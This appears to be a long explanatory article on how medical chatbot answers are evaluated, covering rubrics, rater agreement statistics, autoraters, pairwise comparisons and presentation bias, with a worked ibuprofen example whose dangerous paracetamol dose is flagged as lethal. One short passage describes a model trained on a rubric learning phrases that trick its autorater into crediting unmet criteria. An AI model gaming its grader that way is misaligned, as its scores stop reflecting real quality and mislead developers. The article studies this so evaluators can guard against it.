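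RubricsTree may not have the same effect, because its criteria are different, but their results suggest that anyone who trains a model on a rubric should also have people or models judge the answers without the rubric. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) describes a training method that may reduce the problem by also rewarding precision. The paper reports better factual correctness, conciseness and safety without a loss of completeness.

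### An example with ibuprofen

A 68-year-old woman might ask a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen for knee pain. She has chronic kidney disease and takes ramipril for her blood pressure. Ibuprofen is risky for her because it can reduce blood flow to the kidneys, and ramipril adds to the risk.

On a Likert item, raters might score from 1 to 5 how safe the answer is and how well it suits her. A designer could split this item into six criteria, scored below for two possible answers.

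Answer A is generic. It tells her that ibuprofen often helps with knee pain, that she should take the lowest dose that works, with food, and that people with kidney problems should ask a doctor first. It also says that gentle exercise may help.

Answer B tells her to avoid ibuprofen because she has kidney disease and it could make her kidneys work less well, especially alongside ramipril. It recommends that she ask her doctor or pharmacist before taking any anti-inflammatory tablet. It suggests paracetamol and strengthening exercises instead, and tells her to get medical help promptly if she passes much less urine than usual.

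| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Does the answer refer to the asker's own kidney disease? | No | Yes |
| Does it state that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys? | No | Yes |
| Does it advise people with kidney disease to ask a clinician before taking ibuprofen? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it warn about taking ibuprofen with ramipril? | No | Yes |
| Does it suggest another way to relieve the pain? | Yes | Yes |
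| Does it name a warning sign that needs prompt medical help? | No | Yes |
| **Score** | **2 out of 6** | **6 out of 6** |

The scores probably match what most clinicians would think of the two answers, and a lay rater could produce them without knowing anything about kidneys. But the scores depend on the exact wording of the criteria. If the first criterion were "Does the answer mention kidney disease?", some raters would mark answer A yes for its general remark about kidney problems.

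It also helps if each question asks about only one thing. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at 53,447 cases in which an autorater gave credit for a criterion and three stronger models all disagreed. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. In another 35%, the autorater credited something the answer never stated. Most of the rest involved loose matching, such as accepting an answer because it was on the right topic. If the ibuprofen and ramipril criteria were combined, an autorater might give credit to an answer that met only one of them.

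Suppose answer C is identical to answer B except for one extra sentence, which tells her to take two 500 mg paracetamol tablets every two hours until the pain goes away. That is 12 g in 24 hours, three times the usual adult maximum of 4 g and enough to cause serious liver damage. Answer C still scores 6 out of 6. It refers to her kidney disease, warns her about ibuprofen and ramipril, and suggests another way to relieve the pain, although that suggestion could kill her. Every rater could agree on every item, which would give a perfect kappa.

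### How often rubrics miss dangerous errors

Real rubrics often miss errors like this. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) had one language model insert a single error, such as a wrong dose or a missed contraindication, into each of another model's answers. They then scored the original and altered answers with the rubrics from three medical benchmarks, including HealthBench. Twelve reviewers, most of them doctors or medical students, examined a sample of the errors and judged that about 80% would change a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

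On all three benchmarks, both versions most often got the same score. HealthBench's rubrics did best, scoring the original higher 59.9% of the time when a tie counted as half. Choosing at random would give 50%. Wrong doses were among the errors the rubrics detected least well, though the reviewers all agreed that such errors could change treatment.

A designer could catch answer C by adding a criterion about the maximum dose of paracetamol. In a separate test, Farrow and colleagues found that criteria about specific facts contributed most to distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. When they removed those criteria, the share of difficult cases that ended in a tie rose from 3.6% to 39%. But the designer has to think of each error in advance, and a criterion about paracetamol would not catch an answer that gives a safe dose but tells the woman to stop taking her ramipril.

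A general criterion, such as "Is all of the advice safe?", would cover every possible error. But it would also bring back the broad judgement that the yes/no questions were supposed to replace, and a lay rater may be unable to answer it. When language models applied the criteria in Farrow and colleagues' study, those shared by several questions separated the two versions less well than those written for a particular question (54% against 61%).

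Another option is to check the claims in an answer against outside sources. Farrow and colleagues tried this on 380 pairs that had scored equally on the HealthBench rubrics, using a program that split each answer into claims and searched for evidence on each one. It flagged the planted error in about 78% of the pairs, but it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the originals, so some of those claims may have been mistakes, but a clinician would have to check them.

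## Does more agreement mean better measurement?

The main evidence that developers offer for yes/no rubrics is higher inter-rater reliability, which is also a large part of what Google reported for its boolean rubrics and RubricsTree. Agreement is desirable, but raters could agree perfectly on the ibuprofen checklist and still give full marks to an answer containing a lethal dose of paracetamol. How much agreement proves depends on how the researchers calculated it and what the raters were agreeing about.

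### The case for agreement

Disagreement between raters adds noise to the scores, which makes real differences between chatbots harder to detect. Suppose a new version of a chatbot gives answers that are truly 0.3 points better on a five-point scale, and the true quality of answers has a standard deviation of 0.6. With perfect raters, a developer would need about 64 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If the ICC is 0.4, so that 60% of the variance in the scores is noise, the developer would need about 160 from each. With only 64, they would miss the improvement more often than not.

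Noise also limits how strongly a rating can correlate with anything else, such as medical accuracy. The correlation can't exceed the square root of the rating's reliability, which is 0.63 for an ICC of 0.4. Ratings with very poor agreement therefore can't be good measurements.

The other big advantage of narrow questions is that developers can see from a failed item what to fix, but this also depends on raters agreeing. If one rater says that an answer left out the warning about ramipril and another says that it didn't, the developer learns very little.

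Good agreement doesn't guarantee good measurement. Raters who counted the words in each answer would agree almost perfectly, but their counts would be little help in judging whether the advice was right. Researchers can also raise agreement by dropping the questions people find hard, as the Personal Health Agent team did with some of its items on data analysis.

### Twenty weak questions can make a reliable score

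A total score is usually more reliable than the items that go into it, because random errors on different items partly cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula, which dates from 1910, predicts by how much. If each item has a reliability of r, the total of k items has a reliability of

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

A yes/no item with a reliability of 0.2 is poor, because four fifths of the variance in its marks is noise. The total of 20 such items has a reliability of (20 × 0.2) / (1 + 19 × 0.2), or about 0.83. Most researchers would call that good, even though the individual questions are no clearer.

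This matters when a study compares a long boolean rubric with a short Likert one. A single Likert item with a reliability of 0.5 looks much worse than the boolean total, although it is far more reliable than any one of the 20 yes/no items. Five Likert items like it would also reach 0.83. If raters can answer those five as quickly as the 20 yes/no items, the boolean rubric is no more reliable for the same effort. A fair comparison would give both rubrics the same rater time and report agreement on individual items as well as on totals.

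The formula assumes that the items all measure the same thing and that their errors are independent. Real rubrics often break both assumptions. An item about blood pressure and one about seeing a doctor measure different things, and a hurried rater may get several items wrong for the same reason. The total also preserves any bias that the items share, so if every item slightly favours longer answers, adding more such items makes the total a more reliable measure of length.

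### When almost every answer passes

Kappa causes a different problem. Suppose two raters apply one yes/no item to 100 answers, and each says yes to 95 of them.

| | Second rater says yes | Second rater says no |
|---|---|---|
| **First rater says yes** | 91 | 4 |
| **First rater says no** | 4 | 1 |

The two raters agree on 92 answers out of 100. But two raters who each said yes at random 95% of the time would agree on 90.5% of answers (0.95 × 0.95 plus 0.05 × 0.05). Kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16, which is conventionally called slight agreement.

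Some researchers also report statistics that are less sensitive to this. The prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) is twice the observed agreement, minus one, or 0.84 here. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, gives 0.91. A paper could truthfully report any of these figures for the same 100 answers.

The problem also arises when most answers fail. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had ten physicians mark five models' answers as correct or incorrect. Pairs of physicians agreed on 89.1% of the answers from a very small Gemma model and 82.9% of those from a larger one, yet kappa was lower for the small model (0.618 against 0.656). Only 13.6% of the small model's answers were correct, so physicians would be expected to agree more often by chance.

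When most answers pass, it may be fair to dismiss a low kappa as a statistical quirk for an item such as "Does the answer respond to the question?", but not for "Is the dose safe?", where the developer needs to know about the noes. At least one of the two raters said no to nine answers, and both said no to only one of them. The kappa of 0.16 reflects this disagreement, which is hard to see from the 92% agreement. Publishing the four numbers in the table would be better than publishing any single statistic.

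### How often physicians disagree on HealthBench

HealthBench is the largest test of whether yes/no questions resolve disagreement between experts. OpenAI released it in 2025 with 5,000 health conversations and more than 48,000 yes/no criteria. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things an answer should not do. An autorater normally marks the answers, but OpenAI also collected physicians' marks on 34 criteria that apply across many conversations, to check the autorater.

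Borgohain and Mariathas reanalysed those marks in February 2026. The data contain 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, each recording whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one answer. They marked 77% of criteria as met, so two physicians marking at random would have disagreed about 35% of the time. Kappa is therefore roughly 0.36.

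Borgohain and Mariathas then divided the variance in the marks by source. The criterion accounted for 15.8%, because some criteria are easier to meet than others, and the physician's identity accounted for 2.4%. Neither explained the remaining 81.8%.

The 81.8% includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences between answers that the physicians agreed about, because the statistical model had no term for the individual answer. The published numbers allow a rough estimate of the split. For yes/no marks, the variance between two raters judging the same case is half their rate of disagreement, or about 0.11 here, and the total variance is 0.18. Disagreement therefore makes up about 60% of the total variance, and real differences between answers make up most of the remaining 20 or so percentage points of the 81.8%.

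Sixty per cent is still a lot, and a few unusual physicians didn't account for it. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the marks of seven outliers, the rate of disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Medical specialty and the wording of the criteria also explained little.

Missing information mattered more. Other physicians had labelled some of the conversations by why the right answer might be uncertain. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the user had left out context or phrased something ambiguously, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. They apparently find it harder to agree on an answer to somebody who hasn't said how old they are or what medicines they take than on an answer about a medical controversy.

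Panel designers can act on this by giving raters a fuller description of the person asking. That won't solve the whole problem, because these labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Also, no physician marked the same case twice, so the data can't show how often physicians would disagree with themselves.

The yes/no format did not remove disagreement, and we don't know whether it reduced it, because nobody rated the same answers on a Likert scale. The 34 criteria are also broader than a typical item in a precise boolean rubric. They have to suit thousands of different answers, and most call for a value judgement. Physicians would probably disagree less about a specific factual item, such as whether an answer mentions ramipril.

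### What medical schools learned about checklists

Medical schools were debating checklists long before chatbots existed. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), candidates complete a task at each of several short stations, such as interviewing an actor who plays a patient. The examiner either ticks off a checklist of things the candidate should do or gives a global rating, an overall judgement on a scale.

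Examiners adopted checklists to make marking more objective, but in the 1990s researchers began to doubt that checklists rewarded the right things. *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared medical students, trainees and experienced family doctors. The experienced doctors got the highest global ratings but the lowest checklist scores. An expert may need only a few questions to work out what is wrong, and so loses marks on a checklist that gives a mark for every question.

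The same thing can happen to a chatbot. If a man writes that he has crushing chest pain and a numb left arm, the best reply is probably a few lines telling him to call an ambulance immediately and what to do until it arrives. A rubric might also have criteria for listing possible causes, asking about his medicines, explaining the tests and recommending follow-up. A reply that did all this would score higher, even though reading it could delay his call.

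Checklists don't always improve agreement either. *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* describes a course for 144 trainee doctors. Eight raters marked videos of 22 of them. Agreement between raters (ICC) was 0.30 for the checklist on whether trainees did things correctly, 0.39 for the checklist on whether they did them in time, and 0.50 for a global rating. Checklist scores did not correlate significantly with a knowledge test, while global ratings correlated weakly with it (0.27).

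Later evidence for checklists, across 45 studies of simulated clinical tasks, was stronger than early critics had suggested. *Comparison of checklist and anchored global rating instruments*, on simulated emergencies in children, found inter-rater reliability above 0.9 for both checklists and global ratings, and slightly higher scores on both after training. In *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, which tested 45 physicians on heart scans, both methods distinguished levels of expertise and the checklist was more reliable. However, the checklist's items used a five-point scale, which may be part of the reason. *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, by Homer, Fuller and colleagues, describes a shift from plain yes/no checklists towards key features, which can carry different weights.

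Global ratings have their own weaknesses. *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores*, a study from Saudi Arabia, notes that they are open to subjectivity and bias. Most of the research in their favour concerns expert examiners, so it gives no reason to think that a lay panel's overall impression of a medical answer would be more accurate than its checklist scores.

It may be most useful to collect both overall ratings and checklist scores. Pell, Homer and Fuller (2015), in *Investigating disparity between global grades and checklist scores in OSCEs*, used gaps between the two to find exam stations that weren't working properly. A chatbot developer could do the same by asking a clinician for an overall rating of each answer. If the ibuprofen answer got full marks on the checklist but a terrible overall rating, the developer would know that a criterion was missing.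 Ideally, the clinician would give the overall rating before seeing the checklist, which might otherwise influence it.

### When can an autorater apply the checklist?

Autoraters are attractive because they are cheap and consistent. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) compared five autoraters with six clinicians. The clinicians cost $9.17 per answer, while the most expensive model cost about 12 cents. When the same model rated the same answers again, kappa averaged 0.90.

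Some autoraters come close to expert judgement. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports 93.1% agreement between its judge and physicians (kappa 0.852) on replies to real patients' questions about surgery. On the German questions, the best autorater in Philipp and colleagues' study had a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' consensus, close to the 0.709 between a typical physician and the consensus of the other nine. These questions were short and exam-style, and the physicians had a reference answer to guide them.

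An autorater's scores may even correlate better with an expert panel's scores than a second human panel's do. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), the scores from a group of models had a correlation with the original panel's of 0.68 for diagnosis and 0.52 for safety. The correlations for a second human panel were 0.40 and 0.29, although it rescored just 30 cases, compared with 300 for the models.

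These successes mostly involve clearly defined tasks. *Artificial Authority*, a review of the field, concludes that autoraters can approximate clinicians' ratings when the criteria describe observable properties. That favours narrow yes/no items, such as whether an answer names a particular drug.

#### Agreement depends on the criterion

Results for broader criteria are much less consistent. Williams and colleagues used answers to questions from community health workers in Rwanda, rated from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. The best autorater, a Claude model, matched the clinicians on four of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro was generally too lenient and GPT-5 too harsh. Combining several models raised the number matched to only five.

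The autoraters agreed with each other (mean kappa 0.53) more than the clinicians did (0.32), and much more than they agreed with the clinicians (0.22). On the criterion about demographic bias, almost all the autoraters gave every answer a perfect score, although local clinicians saw some bias. An autorater that always gives the same score is consistent but can't distinguish biased answers from unbiased ones.

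OpenAI's own results look far better. HealthBench reports that GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 shared criteria. Part of the difference may come from using yes/no marks instead of a five-point scale, but matching physicians is also easier when they often disagree with each other.

Tuning the autorater's instructions helps with some criteria and not others, a difference that an average across all criteria would hide. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI CONSILIUM*, tuned the instructions separately for each criterion, then compared the autorater's scores with physicians' on new cases, using a scale from 0 to 3. The average error fell from 1.22 to 0.63 points for factual accuracy and from 0.89 to 0.50 for the treatment plan. For safety, it rose slightly to 1.07. For the quality of the final conclusion, it stayed at 1.67, more than half the scale.

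Missing information, which divided the HealthBench physicians, is also hard for autoraters. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations. Autoraters and clinicians then judged whether the chatbots had responded with appropriate caution. In a sample of 50 replies, the four autoraters judged between 66% and 84% to be appropriately cautious, while two independent clinicians judged 52% and 70% to be so. The autoraters were clearly more lenient than the stricter clinician but not obviously more lenient than the other. The cuts were crude, and 14 of the 33 shortened prompts in the sample were still answerable.

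Autoraters seldom report that they can't judge an answer. Philipp and colleagues allowed raters to abstain if they lacked the expertise. The median physician abstained 13.7% of the time on the hardest questions. Seven of the nine autoraters abstained on about 0.5% of answers or fewer overall.

#### The autorater with the lowest agreement

*Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on finding errors in letters to cancer patients at a German hospital. The set-up that caught the most clinically harmful errors (90%) had the lowest agreement with the experts, a Gwet's AC1 of 0.52 compared with a median of about 0.84. At the other extreme, one model caught only 13% of the harmful errors.

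An autorater can agree with experts more often and still be less useful. Suppose 5 of 100 passages contain a harmful error. An autorater that passes everything agrees with the experts on 95 of them. Another that finds all five errors but wrongly flags 15 other passages agrees on only 85. Anyone choosing by agreement score would pick the first, but most hospitals would want the second, because a clinician can check 20 flagged passages fairly quickly.

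#### Marking its own work

Autoraters also tend to favour answers from their own model, even when they grade with yes/no criteria. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found this bias even where a computer program could check every criterion. On HealthBench, it shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. Criteria about communication and emergency referrals were more vulnerable than those about accuracy, and so were criteria that subtract points. Using several autoraters from different companies reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

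This can change a ranking. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), autoraters generally agreed with specialists about which system was best, but not about the order of the rest. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers so strongly that its ratings had a slightly negative average correlation with the specialists' (−0.20). Combining the autoraters raised the correlation only to −0.07.

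### Training and testing on the same rubric

A developer who trains a model on a rubric and then tests it with the same rubric and autorater can't tell how much of the improvement is real. Suppose a model meets 60% of the criteria, and the autorater wrongly marks a tenth of the unmet criteria as met. The measured score is 64%. Training reinforces whatever raises that score, including phrases that lead to wrong marks. If the trained model still meets only 60% of the criteria, but the autorater now marks half of the unmet ones as met, the score rises to 80%.

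Inter-rater reliability might not reveal this, because the autorater could give identical marks every time and similar models could make the same mistakes. An earlier check against physicians might not reveal it either, because it used answers from before the training, when misleading phrases were less common. Self-preference adds to the risk when the model being trained is also the autorater. Pombal and colleagues warn that models could learn to satisfy their own preferences instead of getting better at the task.

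New test questions alone wouldn't solve the problem, since the model could use the same phrases to answer them. Testing on a different benchmark, as RubricsTree did with HealthBench, is better, but both rubrics may still reward the same padding. The developer also needs to compare the autorater's marks on the trained model's answers with clinicians' marks.

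## How is a side-by-side comparison run and analysed?

Small differences are easier to detect in side-by-side comparisons than in separate scores, but the results can look far more certain than they are if the analysis treats every comparison as independent.

### The procedure

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* is a good model, although its raters were 149 US physicians rather than end users. They compared answers from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool. OpenEvidence ran the survey, paid the raters and came first, so the ranking calls for more caution than the design.

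The first step is to pair the answers and hide the systems' names. Four systems make six possible pairs, so the researchers drew one pair at random each time a physician saw a question.

The next step is to randomise which answer goes on the left, ideally separately for each rater. Some people favour the answer they read first, and if one system's answer were always on the left, this bias would be counted as a preference for that system. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students compared pairs of short stories, and all of them saw a given pair in the same order, so a shared bias towards the left-hand story could be mistaken for agreement about its quality.

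Raters then answer one question for each quality. The physicians judged accuracy, clinical usefulness, source quality, ease of checking and completeness separately. If the only question is "Which is better?", one rater may choose the more complete answer and another the one that is easier to check, and the developer can't tell why they disagreed.

Researchers should decide on the main outcome, how to count ties and which ratings to exclude before anyone looks at the results. The physician study excluded ratings that took less than 10 seconds, and its statistician worked with the systems' names scrambled. Its main analysis tested four systems on five qualities, which gave 20 results. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, there would still be a 64% chance of at least one significant result, so a team that chose its main outcome afterwards could usually find one to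 report.

### Should raters be able to call a tie?

The Personal Health Agent panel had to choose A or B. With a forced choice, a rater who sees no difference has to guess, and the guess counts as much as a firm preference.

Suppose 40 out of 100 raters prefer the agent's answer, 20 prefer the base model's and 40 can't choose between them. If those 40 pick at random, the agent wins about 60% of the comparisons. It would also win 60% if all 100 raters had firm preferences and split 60 to 40, so the win rate doesn't show how many users wouldn't care which system they had.

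The physicians instead used a five-point preference scale, from "A is much better" through "about equal" to "B is much better". On accuracy, they preferred Gemini to Claude in 28.5% of comparisons and Claude to Gemini in 26.4%, so they rated about 45% equal. The scale also recorded how strong their preferences were. OpenEvidence's wins on accuracy exceeded its losses by 24.7 percentage points, but by only 9.6 when the researchers counted just the "much better" ratings, so much of its lead came from slight preferences.

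A scale is usually the better choice for an end-user panel, because developers generally want to know whether a difference matters to users. But people differ over what "much better" means, and a tired rater can pick "about equal" to avoid thinking.

Researchers then have to decide how to count the ties. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) compares three methods, which give very different results for the 100 raters above:

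| Method | Agent's win rate |
|---|---|
| Drop the ties | 67% |
| Count each tie as half a win for each side | 60% |
| Count every tie against the agent | 40% |

Dropping ties gives the most optimistic picture, and it matters most when two systems are close, because ties are most common then. The physician study reported a win difference, which is wins minus losses, divided by all comparisons including ties. Here that is (40 − 20) / 100, or 20 percentage points. Readers can calculate any of these measures if a paper publishes the numbers of wins, losses and ties.

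A tie may reflect the type of question rather than two equally good systems. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) analysed votes between pairs of chatbot answers and found that draws were more common for very easy questions and for those with objective answers. For example, two chatbots will probably both give the usual adult dose of paracetamol correctly, but a tie on that question is a poor guide to how they would handle a complicated patient.

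### What comparison gains and loses

Side-by-side comparison keeps differences in raters' strictness from affecting the result. A strict rater might score two answers 3 and 2 while a lenient one scores them 5 and 4, yet both prefer the first. Comparison can also reveal differences too small to change a score, such as when two answers both deserve a 4 but one is slightly clearer.

Scoring answers separately can miss differences that direct comparison detects. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), an autorater rated pairs of answers as tied 59.8% of the time when it scored them separately, but only 3.9% of the time when it compared them directly. When the separate scores tied but one answer was better, direct comparison identified the better answer 78.5% of the time.

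The best evidence from human experts comes from law. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had a language model write answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. Practising lawyers scored some answers with detailed rubrics and compared others side by side. Individual comparisons matched the intended order 66.9% of the time, against 54.2% for the rubric scores, and took less than half as long. This result favours side-by-side comparison, but it depends on the particular rubrics and on the model having produced three distinct levels of quality. The judges were also experts, who may notice things that a lay panel would miss.

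A side-by-side comparison doesn't show whether either answer is good enough, because a win rate is only relative. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) studied a voting site where users could also say that both answers were bad. They did so in 17.0% of votes and called a tie in another 18.7%. A health panel could offer the same option or, like the Personal Health Agent panel, also ask yes/no questions about each answer.

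Unlike a failed rubric item, a lost comparison also doesn't identify a particular fault in the answer. Yang and colleagues note that preferences are hard to audit once researchers combine them into a ranking.

### Why 850 comparisons are not 850 pieces of evidence

On defining medical terms, the Personal Health Agent won 60.4% of 850 comparisons, with a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. That is about six standard errors above the 50% expected if the systems were equal. If every comparison were independent, a gap this large would occur by chance in roughly one in a billion studies. Yet the Personal Health Agent team reported a p-value of 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

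The comparisons weren't independent because they came from only 50 questions and 17 people. All 17 raters judged the same two answers to each question. If one answer leaves "glomerular filtration rate" unexplained, most raters will mark it down for the same reason, and the seventeenth vote adds very little to the first 16. Each rater also brought the same habits and medical vocabulary to all 50 questions.

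The design effect measures how much information this repetition costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of ratings per question, and ρ is the correlation between two raters' choices on the same question. A correlation of 0 means their choices are no more alike than choices on different questions, and 1 means they always match. With 17 ratings per question and an assumed correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 16 × 0.5 = 9. The 850 comparisons therefore carry about as much information as 850 / 9 ≈ 94 independent ones.

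The standard error grows by the square root of the design effect, so it triples to about 5.0 points. The agent's 60.4% is then about two standard errors above 50%, which gives a p-value of about 0.04. The true correlation was probably higher than 0.5, because Fleiss' kappa for the panel's comparisons was 0.668, and kappa nearly equals the correlation when there are two options. A correlation of 0.668 gives a p-value of about 0.07, and the reported p-value of 0.057 falls between these two estimates.

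The team calculated the published standard error of 1.7 points with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data and measures how much the result varies. The figure is almost exactly what the formula for independent comparisons gives, which suggests that the team resampled individual comparisons. The physician study resampled whole questions, keeping all the votes on a question together, and then repeated the analysis by resampling whole raters.

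Ignoring clustering is a common problem, and *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that it can make standard errors too small by a factor of three or more. The agent's leads on personalisation and citations remained significant in the mixed model (p < 0.001 for both).

### What a mixed model does

The design effect above allows for repeated questions, but not for repeated raters. A mixed model can allow for both. The version in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* can be written for a health panel as

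log(p / (1 − p)) = β + u + v

where p is the probability that a particular rater prefers the agent's answer to a particular question. The overall lean towards the agent is β, which is zero if neither system is better. The question's own tilt is u, since the agent may happen to do well on questions about diabetes. The rater's own tilt is v, since one person may like the agent's style wherever it appears.

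The statistical model estimates how widely the tilts vary, and then how much the estimate of β could have differed with different questions and people. If the tilts are large, a different 50 questions might easily have favoured the base model, so the estimate of β is more uncertain.

For defining medical terms, the estimate of β was 0.664. If the team's model had this form, the agent would win about 66% of the time with a typical question and a typical rater, with a 95% confidence interval from just under 50% to 79%. The raw win rate is lower because it averages over questions and raters that strongly favour one system or the other, which pulls it towards 50%. The agent may well be better at defining terms, but the data are also consistent with the two systems being equal.

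Differences between raters can matter more than differences between questions. In the story study, students preferred GPT-5 to the older GPT-4o in 60.0% of 140 votes. Treating the votes as independent would give a confidence interval of about 52% to 68%, suggesting a real preference, but the mixed model gave 43.4% to 77.5%. GPT-5's lead still looked almost certain when the researchers allowed only for differences between story pairs. It stopped being significant once they also allowed for differences between students, because there were only seven and their tastes varied widely.

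### More raters or more questions?

Extra questions usually help a comparison panel more. The table below shows what different designs would achieve if we assume a correlation of 0.5 and a win rate of 60.4%, and ignore rater tilts.

| Questions | Ratings per question | Total comparisons | Equivalent independent comparisons | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17 | 850 | 94 | 5.0 |
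| 50 | 34 | 1,700 | 97 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 17 | 1,700 | 189 | 3.6 |
| 170 | 5 | 850 | 283 | 2.9 |
| 850 | 1 | 850 | 850 | 1.7 |

Doubling the number of raters on the same 50 questions barely reduces the standard error. Those questions could never provide more information than 100 independent comparisons, however many people rated them. If the same 17 people each judged a separate set of 50 questions, the standard error would fall by two thirds with no extra work for the raters. This would require writing another 800 realistic questions.

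*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) supports this with real ratings. For the same budget, rating each document once gave more stable results than rating half as many documents twice.

The total number of raters still matters, because a handful may have unusual tastes. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) shows that a study's ability to detect differences depends on the total number of raters, even when the numbers of documents and judgements per document are fixed. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that an analysis needs more raters when it tracks each person's behaviour across items. In one dataset, the best number of raters rose from 40 to 100.

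Some advice favours more ratings per item, partly because it concerns other kinds of measurement. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) examined Likert ratings and recommended more raters per item. In the simulations in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), adding items helped more than adding ratings per item when the researchers counted wins, but the reverse was true when they measured average error.

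A sensible design would use many questions and many people, with one or two ratings for most questions. Everyone could also rate a small shared set, since researchers can't measure agreement without some overlap.

### Ranking more than two systems

With three or more systems, a plain win rate can mislead because a system may have faced weaker opponents. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, deals with this by giving each system a strength, s. The probability that system i beats system j is

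P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

Suppose a panel compares three chatbots, and the best-fitting strengths are 3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. The model predicts that A beats B in 3 / (3 + 2), or 60%, of comparisons, B beats C in 2 / (2 + 1), or 67%, and A beats C in 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%. Even if the panel had never compared A with C, the model could predict the result from how each did against B.

Only the ratios between strengths matter. Strengths of 30, 20 and 10 would give the same predictions as 3, 2 and 1, so a high strength doesn't mean that a chatbot's answers are good enough to use. The basic formula also doesn't allow for ties. The physician study used the Davidson model, an extension that does, but treated the resulting ranking as exploratory because it relies on extra assumptions.

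One of these assumptions is that a single number can describe each system. Suppose the panel makes 120 comparisons of each pair. A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 67% of the time, but A and C split their comparisons evenly. This could happen if raters cared about different things in different pairings. The best-fitting model would then predict win rates of about 51% for A over B, 58% for B over C and 59% for A over C, each about nine percentage points from the panel's actual result. The ranking would still put A first and would not show this mismatch, so researchers should publish the win rates for each pair alongside it.

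## How do format, length and source labels sway raters?

Two answers can give the same medical advice and still get different ratings, because one is longer, warmer or better laid out, or because the rater thinks a doctor wrote it. Researchers use the term "presentation bias" for the effect of length, layout, tone, citations or order. "Bias" isn't always a fair word, since a clear layout can help a reader find an important warning. But a developer who wants to know whether a new model gives better advice needs to know how much of its win rate comes from presentation.

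### Length and layout

The French government runs Compar:IA, a site where people put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 of these votes on 116 models. They measured the formatting, length and vocabulary of each answer as it stood when the person voted. They estimated how each feature related to winning, after allowing for which models wrote the answers.

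An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning, and an answer one standard deviation longer had 8% higher odds. These effects are small in any single vote. In an otherwise even contest, 11% higher odds raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 52.6%. But they add up across votes, because a model that formats heavily does so in nearly every answer. Adjusting for presentation moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking, and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, fell 48 places.

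Bold text, headings, lists and length tend to appear together, so it is hard to say which matters most. The estimate for bold text alone was 27%, but it fell to 19% when the researchers accounted for other formatting and to 11% when they added length and language. The votes covered all kinds of subjects, and we can't tell from them whether bold text caused anyone to choose an answer.

Length is an especially difficult case because a longer answer may be better. In the ibuprofen example, the answer that warned about kidney disease and ramipril was longer than the generic one because it contained those warnings. *RSI Arena* (2026) found that, among ten models, those that typically wrote longer answers tended to get higher ratings from people (correlation 0.78). The correlation was still 0.72 after the researchers adjusted the ratings for style. Either the models that wrote more were also better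 in other ways, or the adjustment missed some of the effect of style.

The best evidence on answer length in medicine comes from *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, the June 2026 comparison by US physicians. The table shows each system's win difference (wins minus losses, as a percentage of comparisons) when its answer was the longer of the two and when it was the shorter.

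| System | Accuracy, longer | Accuracy, shorter | Completeness, longer | Completeness, shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 35.9 | 17.2 | 54.6 | 12.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.1 | −23.2 | 29.2 | −41.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.1 | −20.9 | 16.1 | −39.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1 | −25.5 | 18.4 | −37.1 |

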